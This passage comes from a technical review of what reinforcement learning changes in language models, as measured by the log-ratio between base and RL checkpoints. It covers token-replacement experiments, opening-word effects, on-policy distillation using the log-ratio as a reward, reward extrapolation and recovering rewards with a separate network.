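Another way to find out what RL added is to insert some of the RL model's token choices into the reference model's output. In the replacement experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues generated text with the base model but used the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, recovered 90.5% of the RL gain in accuracy on AIME.

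All 1,920 mixed responses started with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. To separate the effect of this word from that of later tokens, they forced the base model to start with it in some conditions and gave it little or no further help.

| Condition (120 AIME problems) | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of the RL gain in pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
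| Base model, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 35.0% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

After the same first word, the RL model's later choices added 5.2 points, while the base model's top tokens added 1.5. This is evidence against token-level sharpening but not against sharpening of whole responses.

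These percentages are quite uncertain. The 95% interval for the 90.5% figure runs from 77% to 109%, and for the AIME 2022 and 2023 problems alone it runs from 64% to 121%. For the 5.2 points from later choices, the interval is 3.1 to 7.6. The base model's own accuracy also varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across repeated evaluations. The shares in the table do not add up like parts of a whole, because an early token changes everything the base model writes afterwards. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504 and nearly double the base model's 3,248.

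The opposite replacement also has a large effect. For Qwen2.5-32B trained with the SimpleRL recipe, *Sparse but Critical* put the base model's choices into the RL model's responses wherever the two next-token distributions differed substantially. Changing about 29 tokens per response was enough to reduce accuracy on AIME 2024 from 25.5% to the base model's level of about 8%. With the DAPO recipe, which had raised accuracy to 44.8%, about 173 tokens had to be changed to reach the base model's level.

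A token can matter for accuracy without having an obvious mathematical role. Zhang and colleagues classified the replacements in 38 correct responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary wording changes, 12% concerned mathematical formatting, and only 2.2% changed a number. Words such as "Wait", which often precede a check, were also rare. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points reduced accuracy to 4.5%.

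A response from the mixed procedure contained about 250 replacements, including swaps between words like "Perhaps" and "Maybe". The log-ratio of a whole response adds up the changes at all of these positions, whether or not they helped the model reach the answer, which makes it harder to interpret.

### The opening word

"Alright" alone recovered about a third of the gain, which is surprising because it contains no mathematics and no instruction. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the longer opening "Alright, I" recovered only 17%. Part of the benefit may come from correcting how the base model reacted to the prompt. In 43% of the mixed responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat template instead of answering.

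Similar effects occur in other models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) searched for two-token openings that made a base model's sampled answers agree with each other, without using the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a period with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Starting every response this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL model. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL version.

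The effect comes from associations in the training data. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the stage. When responses were forced to open with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited sample had an accuracy of 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample.

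The opening explains much more of the RL gain in these experiments than in those of Zhang and colleagues, possibly because the RL stages were not equally demanding. The RL version of Qwen3-14B trained for 300 steps on the MATH problems, while Qwen3-4B trained for 460 steps on a larger and harder set. The generation limits also differed, at about 32,000 tokens for Wang and colleagues and 8,192 for Zhang and colleagues. The share of the gain that an opening recovers therefore depends on the pair of checkpoints and how they are tested.

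This result includes probabilities, which most results on accuracy lack. RL raised the probability of the selected opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. These changes add 1.5 and 2.7 nats, respectively, to the log-ratio of every response that starts with that opening, including wrong ones. The KL divergence between the base and RL models peaked at the first two positions and stayed small afterwards.

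This could affect a comparison of correct and wrong responses. In samples from Olmo-3-7B, 50% of correct responses and 14% of wrong ones began with the period and line breaks. Suppose that this opening raises the log-ratio of each of these responses by 1.5 nats, and that all other openings lose probability in equal proportion, which lowers the log-ratios of the remaining responses by about 0.9 nats. The opening alone would then create a gap of roughly 0.9 nats between the mean log-ratios of correct and wrong responses.

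This gap may be more than a difference in style, because RL may have favoured the opening for leading to more correct answers. In an ideal KL-regularised model, the log-ratio of a first token would include the advantage of choosing it, even if the token had no mathematical meaning. Later tokens in a wrong response would then cancel that gain, so all wrong responses to a prompt would have the same total log-ratio. In a real model, the cancellation may be incomplete, which would leave wrong responses with the preferred opening with a higher log-ratio than other wrong responses.

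To check for this, one can split the log-ratio into a part for the opening and a part for the rest of the response given that opening. If the gap between correct and wrong responses nearly disappears when only the second part is counted, the opening accounts for most of the gap. The comparison should use responses that share an opening, because the opening still affects which continuations are likely.

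### The log-ratio at individual tokens

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also by the Qwen Pilot Team, examines the log-ratio token by token. The researchers scored AIME 2024 responses from three pairs of base and RL models. The log-ratio was close to zero at most tokens. The rest formed two tails, with positive values mostly in text from the RL model and negative values mostly in text from the base model. Entropy and KL divergence, which have no sign, were nearly the same for both sources of text.

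The two tails are not evidence of a task reward. The sign of the average log-ratio depends on which model generated the text, so a purely sharpened model would show the same general pattern.

In a replacement experiment, the base model sampled each token, and the researchers replaced it with a sample from the RL model if its log-ratio was below a threshold. Replacing about 10% of the tokens brought the base model up to the RL model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required even more. Random replacement was much less effective.

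The log-ratio is thus a good guide to which tokens affect accuracy, but sharpening could contribute to this result too. If the base model samples an unlikely token, a sharpened model gives that token a strongly negative log-ratio, so the procedure removes it. One could measure this contribution by replacing the same tokens with the base model's most likely tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did at positions where the two models disagreed.

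*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* also reports that the tokens with the largest positive log-ratios had low probabilities under the base model. Part of the reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so a token with a base probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.11 nats, while one with a base probability of 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. The finding therefore does not necessarily contradict sharpening, which favours likely tokens. A clearer test is to compare tokens at the same position, where token-level sharpening must give the likelier token the higher log-ratio.

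### Equal accuracy, different log-ratios

Pass@k, power sampling and token replacement mainly measure accuracy, and models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in other ways. In a larger run, Qwen3-4B-Base with the RL model's token choices at about 4% of positions had almost the same pass@1 as the RL model (19.0% against 19.8%) but a higher pass@256 (67.5% against 61.4%). The 95% interval for the pass@256 difference is 0.8 to 11.0 points, so its size is uncertain.

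The likelihood scores from Karan and Du come closer to the log-ratio. When scored by their likelihood under Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the GRPO responses clustered at the top of the range and the power samples were more spread out, even though accuracy differed by less than four points. GRPO may have sharpened the model with an exponent above 4 or changed it in some other way, or the sampler may have fallen short of its target. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they include only the base model's log-likelihood and not the RL model's.

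The same limit applies to a test by Yue and colleagues, who found that responses from an RL model were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most predictable responses. They used 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The result is compatible with sharpening, but also with a reward for correctness if the correct responses were already likely under the base model. Computing the log-ratio requires scoring the same responses under the RL model as well.

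Scoring power samples under both checkpoints would be a more direct test, particularly on problems where the sampler keeps returning the same kind of wrong response. Sharpening raises the probability of the most likely response even if it is wrong, while training on a correctness reward should make the log-ratio on a wrong response negative. As with the wrong moves in chess, a positive log-ratio on such a response points to sharpening or to a side effect of training on other prompts. The test needs many problems because no sampler is guaranteed to find the most likely response, and the responses must be of normal length and free of repetition.

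## Using the log-ratio as a reward for another model

A practical way to find out what the log-ratio contains is to use it as the reward for training a different model. If that model gets better at mathematics without a checker, the log-ratio must contain something useful. That could still be sharpening, so the test needs its own controls.

### Direct On-Policy Distillation

Feng and colleagues call their version Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD). It takes the log-ratio between checkpoints of a small model from before and after RL, and uses it to train a student, which is usually a stronger model. The student writes responses to mathematics problems. At each position, the two checkpoints score the student's 16 most likely next tokens, and each token's log-ratio is its reward. A KL penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

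Write Δ(y|x) for the small model's log-ratio, π_S for the student's starting point and β_S for the weight of the penalty. Ideally, the student maximises

average Δ(y|x) − β_S · KL(π ‖ π_S),

and the optimum is

π(y|x) = π_S(y|x) · exp(Δ(y|x)/β_S) / Z(x).

With β_S = 1, a response that RL made three times as likely in the small model gets three times its former weight in the student, before renormalising. In practice, Direct-OPD credits each token with its own log-ratio but not those of later tokens, so training approximates a token-by-token version of this formula.

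Most of the experiments use R1-Distill-1.5B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after RL. RL raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.5% to 51.3%. The second pair, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B and its RL version QuestA, comes from a different training pipeline.

| Student | Source of the log-ratio | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JustRL pair | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
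| Qwen3-4B | JustRL pair | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |
| R1-Distill-7B | JustRL pair | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | QuestA pair | 48.3% → 59.0% | 36.8% → 43.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | QuestA pair | 56.3% → 61.2% | 39.5% → 44.0% |

Each test has only 30 problems, but all ten changes are gains. R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B started out more accurate than JustRL-1.5B, so they were not just catching up with it. Ordinary on-policy distillation, which trains the student to match the small RL model's next-token probabilities, lowered R1-Distill-7B to about 50% on AIME 2024. Subtracting the small reference model's log-probabilities removes weaknesses that the small model had both before and after RL, which probably explains why the log-ratio transfers better than the final policy.

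### Whether the log-ratio is the original reward

Feng and colleagues state that, under KL-regularised RL, the log-ratio is mathematically equivalent to the reward that trained the small model. However, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) report that they trained JustRL for 4,380 steps using GRPO with a correctness reward but no KL penalty or entropy bonus. Feng and colleagues also set the KL coefficient to zero in their own RL runs. The inversion formula therefore does not apply to any of these models.

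The experiments still show that the implied reward is useful, which is a weaker claim than equivalence to a correctness reward.

The JustRL log-ratio probably also rewards shorter responses. During RL, the average response shrank from roughly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000, without an explicit length penalty. Responses were limited to about 15,000 tokens in training, so one cause may be that responses cut off before giving an answer earned no reward. A student model that writes overly long responses could become more accurate by learning to shorten them, without learning any mathematics.

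A preference for boxed answers is a less likely explanation. The small model's RL prompt asked for a boxed answer, while Direct-OPD asked the student for a final line starting with "Answer:", and this change of format slightly improved the transfer. The student's training responses stopped at 2,048 tokens, so many of them probably ended before the final answer, and much of the reward must have concerned how the student began its reasoning. This makes the result harder to explain by a reward for correctness, which in theory is the sum of the log-ratios over the whole response.

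### Whether sharpening could explain the gain

Feng and colleagues checked the student for what they call degenerate sharpening. Its entropy stayed under control during training, and the overlap between the Qwen3 students' most likely tokens and those of the small RL model stayed fairly low. These measurements make collapse and imitation unlikely explanations, but they do not rule out mild sharpening.

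Suppose that RL had only sharpened the small model, with exponent α. Its log-ratio would be (α − 1)·log π_ref(y|x) minus a constant for the prompt, and the student's optimum would be proportional to

π_S(y|x) · π_ref(y|x)^((α−1)/β_S).

If the student and the small reference model gave the same probabilities, this would be ordinary sharpening of the student with an exponent of 1 + (α − 1)/β_S. With α = 1.25 and β_S = 1, the exponent is 1.25. In the earlier four-response example, this lowers entropy from 1.22 to 1.13 nats, a small drop rather than a collapse. Sharpening this mild can still improve accuracy. The tempered-sampling control from Mittal and colleagues, which used this exponent on a different version of Qwen3-4B, gained about as much on AIME 2024 as Qwen3-4B gained from Direct-OPD.

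Low overlap is compatible with sharpening too, since token-level sharpening leaves the student's top 16 tokens at any given position unchanged.

The small model's entropy is no better as evidence. He et al. report that per-token policy entropy stayed around 1.2 to 1.4 throughout JustRL's training. Since responses became much shorter, the entropy of a whole response must have fallen by roughly 40%. The distribution over whole responses may therefore have sharpened even though per-token entropy stayed flat.

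Sharpening can still transfer when the student and the small reference model differ. In that case, the student's accuracy rises at first if the small reference model tends to assign higher probability to the student's correct responses than to its incorrect responses to the same problem. One can test this before training anything by scoring the student's responses under the small reference model and checking their answers.

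### An ablation that would separate the two

A more direct test is to split the small model's log-ratio into two parts and transfer each separately. One fits a sharpening exponent α to the small trained model and its reference, using responses written by the student because the reward will be applied to such responses. The log-ratio is then (α − 1) times the small reference model's log-likelihood, plus a residual. One then trains a separate copy of the student with each part as its reward.

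| Score used as the reward | What a gain comparable to the full log-ratio's would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sharpening part only | The small reference model's preferences are sufficient |
| Residual only | The log-ratio contains something useful beyond the fitted exponent |
| Student's own log-likelihood, times a constant | The student needs no information from the small model |

Feng and colleagues did not include this ablation, and no one else appears to have published it. The runs should end at about the same KL divergence from the student's starting point. Otherwise, the sharpening part might do worse only because it has smaller values and moves the student less.

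If each token is credited only with its own score and the exponent is fitted to single tokens, part of any whole-response sharpening remains in the residual. A gain from the residual would therefore rule out only token-level sharpening as the sole cause. A second set of runs could fit the exponent to complete responses and credit each token with the scores of everything that follows it, but these runs would be noisier and need a longer training horizon.

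A residual that helps the student may not be a reward for correctness, because part of its benefit could come from perturbing the student at all. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a control for this in a related method, which trains the student's internal activations rather than its token probabilities. The training target lies beyond the RL model's activations, in the direction that RL moved them from the base model's. On the JustRL pair, matching the RL model's activations gave an average accuracy of 54.50% over three competition benchmarks, and going further in the RL direction gave 56.38%. A further step of the same size in a random direction gave 55.04%, which is more than a quarter of the gain from the step in the RL direction. The equivalent control for the log-ratio would shuffle the residuals among tokens with similar base probabilities.

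### Unfamiliar text and late positions

The student can also earn a high reward without becoming more accurate. Let p be its next-token distribution at some position. Its average reward there is

Σ p(v) · log [π_RL(v)/π_ref(v)] = KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π_RL).

The student can therefore increase its reward by moving away from the small reference model, even if it also moves away from the small RL model. Suppose that RL raised one token's probability from 10% to 90% and another's from one in 100 million to one in a million. The first has a log-ratio of 2.2 and the second 4.6. Neither small checkpoint would write the second token in practice, so RL never tested it, and its change in probability is a by-product of updates driven by other tokens. A student from another model family might well sample it, and the log-ratio would then strongly reward it.

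Feng and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that the best value depended on the student and the small pair. In some runs, a higher average reward came with lower validation accuracy. They therefore adjust the coefficient during training, raising it by 1% when the average reward is positive and lowering it by 1% when the average is negative. By the identity above, an average reward of zero means that the student is about equally far from both small checkpoints. The method therefore works best when training does not fully maximise the reward. This is another reason to doubt that the log-ratio on the student's text simply measures correctness.

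Late positions in a response also appear to be less reliable. With a fixed coefficient, 40 training steps raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on the two AIME tests from about 42.6% to 48.8% when training responses stopped at 2,000 tokens, but only to 45.6% when they stopped at 6,000. The longer limit improved scores less even though it moved the student further toward the small RL model, as measured on 64 long responses. Feng and colleagues suggest that the student's text becomes increasingly out of distribution for the small checkpoints as it gets longer. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because longer responses also change how much each update depends on early tokens. Training on positions 2,001 to 6,000 alone would be a better test.

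The 2,000-token run changed the student's token preferences at positions as late as 16,000. Still, anyone using the log-ratio to audit a model on text it didn't write should report early and late positions separately and flag tokens to which both checkpoints assign very low probability.

### Multiplying the log-ratio

If the log-ratio is higher for better answers, a student might improve further by training to increase it beyond the RL model's level. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary on-policy distillation already trains on a log-ratio. Minimising the KL divergence from the student to the RL model is the same as maximising the average log-ratio minus the student's KL divergence from the reference model, with equal weights. The paper's method, Generalized On-Policy Distillation (G-OPD), multiplies the log-ratio by a factor λ. If the student starts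 as the reference model, its log-ratio at the optimum is λ times the RL model's, minus a constant that depends on the prompt.

Setting λ above 1 is called reward extrapolation, and it amplifies both sharpening and task reward. If the RL model combines an exponent α with a reward gap of 1/β, the student has an exponent of 1 + λ(α − 1) and a gap of λ/β. An improvement from extrapolation therefore does not show which of the two helped.

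Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by RL, then trained the original model using the resulting log-ratio, multiplied by a factor λ, as the reward. Across four mathematics competitions, the model trained with λ = 1.25 averaged 48.0%, compared with 46.5% for λ = 1 and 46.0% for the RL model. Another 100 steps of RL raised the RL model's average only to 46.9%. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, which they attribute to the model being trained optimizing for extreme peaks in the log-ratio.

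Students trained with λ = 1.25 also wrote longer responses and had higher entropy than those trained with λ = 1. This is modest evidence against pure sharpening, since amplifying a purely sharpening log-ratio should make the student's responses less varied. The result could instead reflect a preference for length, which Yang and colleagues consider a known bias of log-ratio rewards.

In a separate experiment, a 4-billion-parameter RL model was distilled into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Extrapolation worked better when the log-ratio used the larger model's pre-RL checkpoint as the reference instead of the student's starting point. This supports using the checkpoint immediately before RL as the reference.

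Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REOPD*, try to tame the peaks by extrapolating less on tokens where the student and the RL model disagree. They leave the ordinary imitation term alone and multiply the extra push by

exp(−(e^d − d − 1)/0.007),

where d is the RL model's log-probability of the token minus the student's. The weight falls quickly. If the student gives a token 50% and the RL model gives it 55%, the weight is 0.51, and if the RL model gives it 60%, the weight is 0.08. A second mechanism adjusts the overall strength for each batch.

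REOPD scored 47.66% on mathematics, against 47.47% for a fixed factor of 1.25, a difference of about seven responses out of 3,840. Removing the token weights while keeping the batch mechanism lowered the score to 43.39%. The fixed factor of 1.25 did well without token weights, so the weights may matter mainly when extrapolation is strong, as in the full method, where the average factor rose to 1.85 late in training. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the weights measure agreement rather than correctness, so they cannot detect when both models are wrong about a token.

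Extrapolation does not help every pair of reference and RL models. Li and colleagues ran it on four pairs, with three training seeds each. The table compares average accuracies on mathematics competitions, but the studies used different competitions.

| Study and model | Before RL | RL model | Student, λ = 1 | Student, λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% |
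| Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, R1-Distill-1.5B | 39.0% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 65.6% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.0% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Phi-4-mini | 15.1% | 18.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

The first two rows are not independent, because their RL models score the same on every mathematics test and may well be the same checkpoint. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the student with λ = 1 also did worse than the untrained student on three of the four pairs, so some of the poor performance comes from the distillation procedure rather than from extrapolation.

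Li and colleagues attribute the worse results above λ = 1 to sampling noise. Their version scores only the token the student sampled, and the variance from the extra weight on the log-ratio grows with (λ − 1)². This fits the poor results at λ = 2, where the measured variance was 12.6 times that at λ = 1, but not the decline at 1.25. They found the lowest variance near λ = 1.14, and since the variance is quadratic in λ, it should be slightly lower at 1.25 than at 1. A systematic bias in the log-ratio seems a better explanation for that decline. On the JustRL pair, larger factors also led to longer responses, and the share that were correctly formatted fell from 92% at λ = 0.5 to 64% at λ = 2.

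Direct-OPD obtained gains from the same JustRL pair. It avoids some of the noise by averaging over 16 candidate tokens instead of scoring one, and it avoids the less reliable late positions by stopping at 2,000 tokens. A student's failure to improve is therefore weak evidence that a log-ratio contains no task reward.

### Fitting a separate reward network

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the log-ratio from sampled text alone, without using the two models' probabilities. For each prompt, the method takes one response from the aligned model and four from its baseline, and trains a 98-million-parameter network to pick out the aligned model's response. The network gives each response i a score R_i, and the predicted probability that response i came from the aligned model is exp(R_i) divided by the sum of exp(R_j) over all five responses. The best possible scores equal the log-ratio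 plus a constant for each prompt.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and both rewards ranked a pair of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. A new model trained on the recovered reward won 48% of comparisons with the original aligned model, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. A model trained only to imitate the aligned model's responses won 38.5%.

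These are the most direct checks of a recovered reward against a known one, but the setting is favourable because training had a KL penalty and the rewards were graded scores learned from human preferences rather than a program's check of a final answer. A network fitted to a purely sharpened model would recover a preference for text that is likely under the base model equally well. For a reasoning model, one should therefore compare the recovered reward's correlation with correctness to that of base log-likelihood alone.

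A separate network may still generalise differently from the log-ratio. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of reward model trained from the same language models, on the same preference data and with the same loss. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio as its score, while an explicit one computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the response. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds.

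The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit models on the original type of data and on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, which were new domains, they did as well or better. According to the theoretical analysis, the weakness arises because implicit models rely on specific tokens. Raising the log-ratio of one response may leave that of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase contains different tokens. An explicit model is less sensitive to the change in wording if the two responses have similar internal representations.

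Razin and colleagues reject another explanation, that an implicit model does worse because it must also learn to generate good responses. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit version chose the valid route over an invalid one in 99.3% of test cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit version, but it generated no valid routes. This is possible because the log-ratio measures relative change. If training doubles the probability of every correct response from one in a billion to two in a billion, their log-ratios rise by 0.69 while the model's accuracy remains practically zero. This helps explain how a weak model's log-ratio can guide a stronger student.

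These reward models learned from labelled pairs of responses instead of through RL, so the size of the effect may differ for a reasoning model. The effect is easy to check for a given pair of checkpoints by rewording correct and wrong solutions, keeping the mathematics and final answers the same, and scoring both versions under both models. A reward for correct answers should give a solution and its paraphrase the same log-ratio. Sharpening should produce a difference proportional to the change in base log-likelihood, and any further difference comes from a preference for particular wording or from noise.
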